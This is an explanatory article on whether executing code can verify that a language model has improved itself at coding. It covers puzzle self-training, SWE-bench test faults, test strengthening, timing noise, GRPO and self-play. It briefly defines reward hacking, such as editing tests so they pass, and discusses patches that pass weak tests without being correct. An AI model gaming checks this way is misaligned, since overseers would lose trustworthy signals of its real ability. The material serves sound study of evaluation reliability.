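# Can running code verify that a language model has improved itself at coding?

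## What it means to verify self-improvement by running code

Large language models are neural networks that generate text, including working computer programs. Running a program lets anyone compare what it does with what it should do. Researchers therefore run the code a model writes and use the results to train its next version. When the model also supplies the exercises, or rewrites the software around itself, people call the process self-improvement, and they often call the improvement "verified" because the code ran and passed its checks.

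That word covers several quite different claims. How much support a passing run gives depends on which of them the speaker has in mind.

### The parts of the process

An execution environment is an isolated computer, usually a container (a sealed-off bundle of files and software that behaves like a separate machine), in which generated code runs while the system records its behaviour. Isolation protects the host from code that deletes files and stops one run from leaving anything behind for the next. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that gives every trial a fresh environment. The agent works there on a repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project, and the system judges the final state by running checks. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, reports more than 10,000 such environments, based on real software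 issues in thousands of repositories and nine programming languages.

A test suite is a set of programs that run the code under test and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. For example, a test for a sorting function might pass in the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test suite or a second language model that grades the first model's answers. Both kinds of verifier rely on a specification, a statement in words or formal logic of what the program should do.

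Verifiers sometimes accept wrong programs (false passes) and reject correct ones (false fails). Reward hacking means passing the verifier without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time *t* as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Σ is the scaffold, which many papers call a "harness". It is the code around the model that turns it into an agent, and the paper divides it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Either part can improve while the other stays fixed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the weights to make outputs that pass an automatic check more likely. Other systems leave the weights unchanged, rewrite their own scaffold and keep the versions that score higher.

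Ren and colleagues also require that the change last. A model that reads an error message and repairs its program in the same session has changed only its temporary working state, which disappears when the task ends. Self-improvement requires a new version of the system, made from data, tasks or code changes that the model or agent itself produced. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require the improvement loop to run without continuous human supervision and each round to build on the last, but they explicitly allow outside verifiers, such as a test suite or a Python interpreter.

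### A small example: programming puzzles

The cleanest case of checking by execution is the programming puzzle, a format that Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021), in *Programming Puzzles*, introduced. A puzzle is a function f, and a solution is an input x for which f(x) returns True. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, give an example that OpenAI's Codex model generated. With the variable renamed, it comes to this:

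```
def f(x):
    return x + 50000 == 174653
```

Codex's solution was a one-line program that subtracts 50000 from 174653 and outputs 124653. f returns True for 124653 and False for 124652, so checking the solution doesn't require an answer key or anyone to read the program. The only other requirement is a time limit, because a candidate program might loop forever.

Very hard problems fit the same format. One of Schuster and colleagues' puzzles requires a factor of a 60-digit number. Finding the factor takes serious number theory, but a single division is enough to check it. The format excludes many tasks, however, including interactive ones and those that depend on natural language, images or common sense.

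Haluptzok and colleagues built a training loop on these puzzles. The model receives a sample of human-written puzzles without solutions and continues the list with new ones. A filter discards about half of the new puzzles because they are duplicates, invalid code or solvable with a small constant or a common string. The model then makes 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle. The interpreter runs every attempt with a one-second limit, and the pipeline keeps at most eight correct solutions per puzzle, preferring the shortest. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own puzzles and checked solutions.

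They tried this on three small open models from the GPT-Neo family and tested them on 228 human-written puzzles kept out of training. They measured Pass@100, the share of puzzles solved in at least one of 100 attempts. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, improved from 7.5% to 20.6%, or from roughly 17 puzzles to roughly 47. Allowing 100 attempts is reasonable for these puzzles because a solver can run f on its own candidates and submit one that works, though most programming jobs don't come with such a function.

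Haluptzok and colleagues tested how much the interpreter contributed by training the same 2.7-billion-parameter model on a million puzzle-solution pairs from the much larger Codex, once with wrong solutions left in and once with only checked ones. The model scored 21.5% with the unchecked data and 38.2% with the checked data. It still reached 15.4% when trained on checked data from a sibling model about a twentieth of its size, which is hard to explain as imitation of a better programmer. But the comparison of checked and unchecked data used only Codex's output, so it doesn't show how much the model would have gained from its own unchecked output.

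This was 2022, with small models and toy problems. Training pipelines in 2026 run checks of the same kind on whole repositories.

### Five claims under one word

Someone who calls a self-improvement step "verified" may be claiming any of the following:

1. This program does what someone asked for.
2. The new version of the model or agent solves more coding tasks than the old one.
3. The new version is better at producing further improvements.
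4. The new version is more capable in general, outside coding as well.
5. The new version is aligned with what people want.

In the puzzle experiment, each check inside the loop covered only a single program, testing whether a particular x made a particular f return True. To show that the fine-tuned model solved more puzzles than its predecessor, Haluptzok and colleagues had to run a separate test of both versions on the same unseen problems. Tasks reserved for such a test are called a held-out set. A loop that produces several candidate versions also needs a selection set (the tasks used to choose between them) and a gate (the rule for deciding whether a proposed version replaces the current one).

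The 2022 evidence on further improvement is mixed. After a first round of training on 25,000 pairs, the models produced valid, solved puzzles much faster, so the second round could use a million pairs. In that sense the new versions were better at making training data. But training on forty times as much data produced only a small additional gain. Haluptzok and colleagues noted that performance may have plateaued, and stopped after two rounds because more would have cost too much.

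The researchers did not test general ability, and they warned that training on puzzles alone would probably damage the model's grasp of ordinary language. They did not measure alignment either, and running the code could hardly have helped, because it only checks whether f returns True. For example, some of the generated puzzles contained expletives that appear nowhere in the human-written set, and an expletive in the source code does not affect that result.

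A hypothetical case fully separates the claims. Suppose a model generates a million puzzles like the one above, changing only the numbers, solves them all by subtraction and trains on the results. The interpreter confirms that all million programs are correct. The new version subtracts perfectly but still fails every other coding task that the old version failed. Haluptzok and colleagues make the same point about a dataset of trillions of sums, which they call useless outside arithmetic. The new version's next batch of exercises is more subtraction. It is also worse at English, and if the old version would write a password stealer for anyone who asked, the new one will too.

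### Why run the code, and what a run leaves out

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that checking code by reading it is tedious, but anyone who has test cases with ample coverage can quickly check any proposed solution. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree. He concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the "verifier's law". Code with good tests has most of these properties. A single pass or fail doesn't rank solutions by degree, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples does.

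A run is also repeatable, or can be made so, meaning that the same program should give the same result on the same input in the same environment. Haluptzok and colleagues, for example, had to hold a Python setting constant to make set operations behave identically from run to run. Repeatability is a separate engineering problem at the scale of current training, and the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) lists stability and reproducibility under heavy parallel use among the requirements for its code sandbox.

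For self-improvement, the most valuable property of running code is probably that the result does not depend on the model's own judgement. A model may confidently explain why its program works, but the explanation has no effect on what happens when the program runs. If the model graded its own work instead, its mistaken judgements would go unchecked into the next round of training.

However, this independence is limited to what the check tests, and in the puzzle loop the model also wrote the checks. Haluptzok and colleagues read a sample of the generated puzzles and found some that "did not test what they appeared like they should test". One has a parameter named "side" that actually constrains the perimeter of a triangle, so a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 1 satisfies it. The interpreter ran that puzzle correctly even though the puzzle itself was confused.

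The same thing happens in everyday use, where developers often have an AI tool write the code and the tests together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that generated tests can share the agent's mistaken assumptions. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such tests are no longer independent evidence, so the user has to check the tests as well as the code. Haluptzok and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring the gain by using 228 puzzles written by people.

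Even when people write the tests, the main reservation remains, because a test checks only what someone wrote down. In a puzzle, f is the whole specification, but ordinary software starts from a request in words, and the tests capture only part of it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, calls every verifier a proxy for human intent. It describes unit tests, the small tests that programmers write for individual functions, as fairly robust and needing few resources, but covering only a thin layer of that intent. It also argues that for today's coding agents, producing a sophisticated candidate solution has gone from being harder than checking it to being easier than checking it reliably.

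The Qwen Team and Wei disagree mostly about how often good tests exist. Wei's argument about code depends on ample test coverage, and the Qwen Team doubts that anyone can count on having it. One of Wei's own examples gives some support to the Qwen Team's view. He says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but it takes much longer to find out whether the site stores passwords safely or stays up with a million people on it.

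*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a coding task in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it, and calling a function named flush sends it at once. In one part of Django, calling flush had no effect, and the task was to make it work. A Qwen coding model wrote a patch that flushes the output automatically after every write, but calling flush explicitly still has no effect.

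The project's official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output stream received a flush at any point. The stream had received two, both from the writes, so the patch passed. When Gao cleared the record after a write and then called flush by itself, nothing reached the stream. The patch also crashed on output objects that support writing but not flushing, which the original code had handled. A second model, Devstral, fixed the bug properly and also passed the official test.

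This is one patch to one bug, so it doesn't show how common such passes are. The official test would have caught the patch if it had cleared the record just before the call to flush and checked it again just after. Nobody had much reason to write those two lines until a program flushed in the wrong place.

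## How a test suite judges a single program

Fixing Gao's flush bug required a small change to a large existing project, and much of the recent evidence on faulty tests comes from tasks of that kind. These tasks usually follow the format of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems). Every SWE-bench task is a real problem that a human developer has already solved.

### One task from start to finish

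On GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, users report problems as "issues". A developer who fixes one sends the project a pull request, which proposes code changes and often includes new tests. Once the maintainers accept a pull request with tests, a benchmark builder has a description of the problem, the code before the fix, a working fix (the "gold patch") and tests for that fix.

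One such task, which Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, discuss, concerns how Django passes a database password to the PostgreSQL client program. The issue was a request to do this with Python's subprocess.run function, putting the password in an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Grading goes as follows:

1. The grading system restores Django's code to its state just before the fix.
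2. The model receives that code and the text of the issue, without the tests or the gold patch, and writes a patch of its own.
3. The system applies the model's patch to a clean copy of the old code in a container and adds the tests from the original pull request.
4. It runs two groups of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass on a corrected version. The Pass-to-Pass tests already passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against patches that break something else.
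5. If every test in both groups passes, the result is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

A patch that fails one test out of forty gets the same 0 as an empty patch. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks, runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore break code that those tests don't cover and still score 1. It can also score 1 with code that no maintainer would accept.

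Most of the tasks are small. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers estimated an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half come from Django.

### Building tasks by the thousand

Training needs far more tasks than people can assemble by hand, so developers automate the work. The hard part is usually getting an old version of a project to install and run its tests. The pipeline behind *GLM-5* analyses how a project installs, generates the commands that run its tests, and has a language model write small programs that turn the test output into a list of passes and failures. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests are found and their results repeat from run to run. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), agents wrote the environment and the verifier,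 and revised both whenever a run failed.

All of this automation depends on one validity check, which *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes. The pipeline first adds only the new tests to the old code and runs the tests, which must fail. It then applies the known fix and reruns the tests, which must pass.

The check confirms that the environment works, that the tests can distinguish the old code from the fix, and that at least one solution can pass. But it runs the tests on only those two programs, and a model could write countless others. It therefore doesn't establish that the tests reject wrong patches or accept correct patches that differ from the known fix.

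The password task shows how a wrong patch can pass a test. The test sets the password to "secret" and checks that PGPASSWORD contains "secret". The gold patch converts the password to text because subprocess.run accepts only text in environment variables. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches from coding agents that leave out this conversion. These patches pass the test but fail when the password is a number.

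OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of the opposite fault. Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, was ignoring type hints (notes about what kind of value a variable holds), and the issue was a request to use them. The original developer wrote a helper function named get_annotation, and the test file imports it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, the test file crashes on import and the patch scores 0. The validity check can't catch this, because the function is missing from the old code and present in the gold patch, as the check requires.

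### What a pass is worth

The 25 password patches are false passes, and a working pyreverse patch without get_annotation is a false fail. The probability that a passing patch is correct depends on how often each error happens and how often the model writes correct patches.

Suppose a correct program passes the test suite with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.20. Suppose also that a model makes 2,000 attempts at manageable tasks, where 60% of its attempts are correct, and 2,000 at tasks nearly beyond its ability, where 5% are correct.

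| | Manageable tasks | Very hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 1,200 | 100 |
| Correct programs that pass | 1,140 | 95 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 1,900 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 160 | 380 |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 88% | 20% |

In general, if a share p of the attempts is correct, the probability that a passing program is correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)).

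The tests are the same in both columns, but on the very hard tasks the model writes so many wrong programs that false passes outnumber correct ones. The measured pass rate therefore overstates the model's ability, since 475 of 2,000 attempts (24%) pass although only 5% are correct. For a pass on these tasks to be as trustworthy as one on the manageable tasks, the tests would have to accept only about 0.7% of wrong programs instead of 20%.

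So the same tests are weakest on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. This makes self-improvement harder to verify, because a better model would differ most from its predecessor on those tasks.

The calculation assumes that the two error rates stay fixed as tasks get harder, and they may not. Wrong attempts at a very hard task may fail obviously, for example by crashing at once, which would make false passes rarer. But harder tasks don't seem to come with better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the same format, scores on the tasks they sampled fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

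### How faulty real tests are

SWE-bench Verified should be a favourable case. To create it, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 of those problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as the name get_annotation. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the problem description left out. One of these problems came from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics function, but the description given to the model covered only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

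OpenAI audited 138 problems that it expected to be flawed, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. That is still well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025, after checking by hand 40 of the problems that none of the five best systems of the time had solved. The audit was also better suited to finding tests that are too strict, because it sampled problems that o3 often failed. Tests that are too lenient would tend to be among the problems o3 always passed, which the audit left out.

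OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks a few months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports the results. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the code investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five engineers looked at each task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

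Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true figure could be higher. The faults were overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. Poor coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, but in only 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review, which suggests that missing checks are harder to notice than excessive ones.

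According to that audit, the best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at most 73% are sound, so the best model must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, a model has to guess the unstated detail or remember it from training. OpenAI did find signs that models remembered details of the older benchmark. While solving one Django task, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the tests needed but the problem description did not explicitly require.

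#### Wrong patches that pass

To find false passes, Yu and colleagues ran a strengthened test suite on 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the benchmark's 30 highest-ranked systems. The stronger suite rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it from first place to fifth.

That 19.8% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, while the 0.20 in the worked example is the share of wrong patches that pass. The study's numbers allow a rough estimate of the second share. Thirty systems attempting 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts, so 3,959 failed the official tests. Even if all 3,959 were wrong, 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches passed, or about 36%.

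Both figures depend on the new tests being correct. Yu and colleagues checked the tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details peculiar to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15.2%. They also read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

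Some of these verdicts are debatable, including the one in the paper's leading example. As the paper summarises it, the issue about the PostgreSQL password doesn't mention numeric passwords. One could call the 25 patches wrong because they crash on such a password, or call the new test too strict because nobody asked for that case. Adding more tests can't settle the question, but a more detailed issue would.

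#### Right patches that fail

False fails are harder to prove than false passes. A wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task as overspecified when both models answered no. On 206 tasks already classified through earlier human reviews and agent results, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks.

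In one flagged task, a Django date-selection widget crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The issue requested a fix for the crash but didn't specify what the widget should return instead. The test accepts only the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the user's input, as the widget already did for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu ran code to check the language model's opinions of the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the flagged tests to remove only the requirements that the description didn't specify. The researchers counted a rewritten test only if it still failed on the old code and still passed on both the gold patch and the patches that had solved the original task. They then reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed the Fail-to-Pass tests but broken nothing else, and 61% now passed.

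Loosening any test lets more patches through, so that number means little without a control. Aggarwal and Hu ran two, both on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged:

- In the forced control, Claude had to loosen one requirement of each test even though the tests were supposedly fine. Of the failed patches, 29% then passed. Most of those came from just five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that the researchers read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. In other words, much of the 29% came from damaging good tests.
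- In the other control, Claude did not see the earlier verdicts and could decline to change anything. It left all 79 tests alone, so no patches changed from fail to pass. With the same instructions on the flagged tasks, 49% of the failed patches passed.

The forced control is more convincing because in the other control Claude was partly repeating its own earlier judgement. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that strict tests reject many correct patches. It doesn't show that 61% of the failed patches were correct, and Aggarwal and Hu present their adjusted scores as upper bounds.

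The models flagged hard tasks far more often than easy ones. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems solved, compared with 5% of those that at least nine in ten systems solved. Some of a benchmark's apparent difficulty may therefore come from bad grading. For a model at the edge of its ability, this adds to the problem in the table, because false passes already outnumber the correct programs that pass, and strict tests also reject some correct programs.

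On SWE-bench Verified, the two kinds of error shift scores in opposite directions. Correcting for false passes lowered the top systems' scores by an average of 14.6 points in Yu and colleagues' study, while correcting for false fails raised them by at most 7 to 12 points in Aggarwal and Hu's. An overall score could therefore be roughly right even if the grades of many individual patches are wrong. Such a score might be good enough for a rough ranking, although each correction changed the ranks of nearly all of the top 30 systems. The wrong grades are a bigger problem in training, where the model learns from individual patches.

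### Making tests stronger

Adding tests can catch errors that a small suite misses, but only if the new tests cover the behavior that the program gets wrong. HumanEval, an early benchmark of short Python functions, had only a handful of tests per problem. In 2023 a project called EvalPlus generated about 80 times as many, running a reference solution on each new input to get the expected output. This works well when a function takes simple inputs and has one right answer. In a large project it is harder to know which inputs to try. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) includes a task to build a layout engine for web pages. Only two of the task's public tests covered floating elements (boxes that text flows around), and an agent's engine passed every public test but still sized floats incorrectly. The hidden test suite had 22 tests of floats.

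Mutation testing looks for weak spots in a test suite. The tester puts a small fault in a correct program and checks whether any test fails. Suppose a function returns True for people aged 18 or over, and its tests try ages 10 and 40. Changing "18 or over" to "over 18" gives a wrong program that passes both tests, which shows that the suite needs a test at exactly 18. The idea dates from the 1970s, when the faults were mechanical changes such as replacing a plus with a minus.

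Yu and colleagues used a language model to write subtler faults. It started from the gold patch and produced patches that looked plausible and passed the official tests but behaved wrongly. Three models voted on whether each one really differed from a correct solution. The system then wrote tests to reject the wrong patches that got through, and loosened any test that rejected a correct one. In their measurements, this helped more than running more of the code did. A test that runs a line without checking the result rarely finds anything wrong with it. Newly generated tests caught at least one false pass in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that no test had reached raised that to 198, and adding tests built from faulty patches raised it to 251.

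In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule that every correct output must satisfy, and the computer runs the program on thousands of random inputs and checks each output against the rule. For a sorting function, the rule might be that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. Nobody has to work out the expected answers, but the rule may be incomplete. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this one, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

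Differential testing compares two programs on the same inputs. Zeng and colleagues' benchmark grades a database engine partly by comparing its output with that of SQLite, a widely used database. When an agent moves an old web application to newer software, the benchmark replays recordings of the original's behavior to check the new version. Some agents in the study made similar comparisons without being told to. One compared its upgraded application with the original, found that two web requests behaved differently, and undid the change responsible. But agents that relied on tests they had written themselves tended to confirm their misreadings of the task.

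Comparing a program's output with that of a second program requires a second program that can be trusted. If that program has bugs, the comparison treats its wrong output as correct. The comparison also can't distinguish a fault from a harmless difference. For example, if an issue doesn't specify the order of a list, two correct programs may return the items in different orders.

#### Testing the tests on many patches

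All these methods produce new tests, and researchers still usually check new tests with the two-program validity check. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a much harder check. They gathered 619 tasks and, for each, an average of 45 patches that pass the official tests and 89 that fail them. They first removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too strict. They then had coding agents write their own test suites for the issues, and ran every suite on every patch.

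GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result. Its suites passed the ordinary validity check on 59.3% of the tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.2%. A suite fails this stricter standard if it misjudges even one of more than a hundred patches, so the averages are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's suites were more balanced, rejecting 85.9% of the wrong patches and accepting 66.8% of the correct ones.

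By these figures, a correct patch is about 4.7 times as likely as a wrong one to pass Claude Opus 5's suites, almost the same ratio as in the earlier worked example (0.95 to 0.20). If a model is right 5% of the time, a patch that passes these suites again has only about a 20% chance of being correct. The example's error rates were therefore not too pessimistic for tests that today's best models write, at least on issues that Lu and colleagues selected for being hard to test.

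Like all the others, their study has the weakness of relying on the official tests to decide which patches count as correct. In a task about Caddy, a web server, GPT-5.6 Sol's suite didn't check the order of a list of network addresses. The official tests do, so the suite accepted a patch that counts as wrong. But the issue doesn't specify an order, so the official tests may be at fault rather than the suite. The suite also required an error when a setting was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests did, so it rejected a patch that counts as correct.

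Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on examples of test writing. The model met the severe standard on 3.2% of tasks when they chose the examples by how well the resulting tests sorted many patches, and on 2.3% when they chose the same amount of data by the ordinary validity check. They did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

### Grading speed

Sometimes the task is to make working code faster, and a pass or fail on correctness isn't enough. The usual rule is that the new program must be correct and also faster than a threshold. Zeng and colleagues write the reward as

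r = c × v,

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution and 0 otherwise. A fast program with wrong outputs gets nothing, and neither does a correct program that is too slow. The thresholds in their benchmark run from 1.2 times the original speed to 37.6 times. Of the attempts that missed full credit, 88% had correct outputs and weren't fast enough, so in practice the stopwatch usually decides.

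The speedup is an average over several functions, and a function that gets slower counts as unchanged. An agent can therefore slow one function down without losing credit for the others. The correctness tests matter more here than in an ordinary bug fix, because one way to speed up a program is to remove work that no test checks. The benchmark tests correctness and speed on different inputs so that a program can't store its answers during the correctness check and return them during the timed run.

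Unlike correctness, speed varies from run to run, depending on what else the machine is doing. When *Accelerate Bench* (2026) timed the same finished programs repeatedly, the typical variation in speedup was about 3%. This matters when a program's speedup is close to the threshold for passing. Suppose the threshold is 1.20 and the program's true speedup is 1.19. If the measurements scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%, the program will pass on a single run about 39% of the time. Averaging 30 independent runs reduces that to about 6%. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) cites 30 runs as the commonly recommended minimum and notes that two well-known benchmarks, EffiBench and Mercury, run each program once.

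Noise distorts timings more when tests are short. A random delay of one millisecond adds 50% to the running time of a program that takes two milliseconds, but only 0.1% to that of a program that takes a second. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) therefore moves to larger, longer-running tests before comparing ways of rewarding speed.

Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the result depends on the machine. A natural way to validate a speed task is to check that the reference patch runs faster than the old code. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the reference patches of three benchmarks on several machines, and in all three, some patches were slower than the old code in at least one run. SWE-Perf did worst. Its reference patches reduced running time by a median of 0.03%, so a slight shift in timing can reverse the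 result. The other two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, held up better because their reference patches save much more time.

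## Training a model on the results of running its own code

A test run grades one program. To improve the model that wrote it, a training system has to turn passes and failures into changes in the model's weights. Haluptzok and colleagues did this by training the model to imitate only the correct solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the failures, by comparing several attempts at the same task.

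### Eight attempts at one task

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, describe the usual procedure for code:

1. The model writes K different programs for one task. K is often 8.
2. A sandbox runs each program against hidden tests. Program i gets a reward Rᵢ of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm calculates each program's advantage,

   Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

   where μ is the mean of the K rewards and σ is their standard deviation.
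4. The algorithm changes the weights to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Researchers call this method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It usually limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text, a technique known as clipping.

Suppose two of eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. Other results give these values:

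| Programs that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none fail |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. But if all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm doesn't favor any program over another. (Implementations add a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

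This happens often on hard tasks. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time. If it has a 60% chance, all eight have the same result less than 2% of the time. Developers therefore select tasks of medium difficulty. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) include a task in one of their training sets only if an earlier version of the model solved it in one to three of four trials.

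Lenient tests distort this signal. With the error rates from the earlier worked example, every program fails the tests in only 11% of groups on a task that the model solves 5% of the time. Most groups seem useful for training, but most of the rewarded programs are wrong.

Even an accurate pass or fail result contains little information. Cao and He point out that every part of a long patch gets the same credit, even when a single missing import caused the failure. One remedy is to give partial credit, as Mishra and colleagues do for a C++ exercise on phone numbers. They run twelve checks and set the reward to the number of passes minus the number of fails, divided by twelve. A program that passes ten checks gets 2/3, and one that passes six gets 0.

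Cao and He instead train a second model, a critic, to predict which programs will pass. The critic's scores influence the coding model only to the extent that they rank the group's programs in the same order as the test results do. On six benchmarks of short functions and contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.0% before training, 40.1% after supervised fine-tuning on example solutions, 44.9% with ordinary RLVR and 48.3% with the critic.

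### Letting the model set its own exercises

In self-play, the model also produces the tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system in which one model alternates between two roles, a proposer that makes up exercises and a solver that attempts them. Every exercise comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, with input 3 and output 7. The solver may face any of three kinds of task:

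- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, and any input that gives 7 is correct. This is essentially a programming puzzle of the kind that Schuster and colleagues introduced.
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The solver sees half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half.

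Only induction requires the solver to write code.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer supplies a program and an input but no answer. Python runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing or uses certain packages that could damage the environment. Python then runs it again and rejects it if the output changes. A program that returns a random coin flip would pass this check half the time. The output of a valid program becomes the correct answer.

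The answer can't be wrong, and the problem with Haluptzok and colleagues' confused triangle puzzle can't arise, but only because there is no separate statement of what the program should do. In induction tasks, the model also writes a description of the program, and nothing checks whether it matches the program.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed:

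- If s is 0 or 1, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − s.

The proposer therefore earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for a task that it gets right in seven of eight. Both roles lose points for badly formatted responses. Zhao and colleagues started training with one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and then let the model build on its own earlier exercises.

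They tested the trained models on human-written coding problems:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before | 80.5 | 69.3 | 19.9 | 56.6 |
| after self-play | 83.5 | 69.6 | 31.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 73.2 | 65.3 | 17.5 | 52.0 |
| after self-play | 71.3 | 69.1 | 25.3 | 55.2 |

The coder model's average was 0.3 points higher than that of the best comparison model trained on human-written coding tasks, but the two started from different Qwen variants. Most of the coder model's gain came from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the coder model's 3-point rise there means it solved five more problems, and the general model's decline means it solved three fewer.

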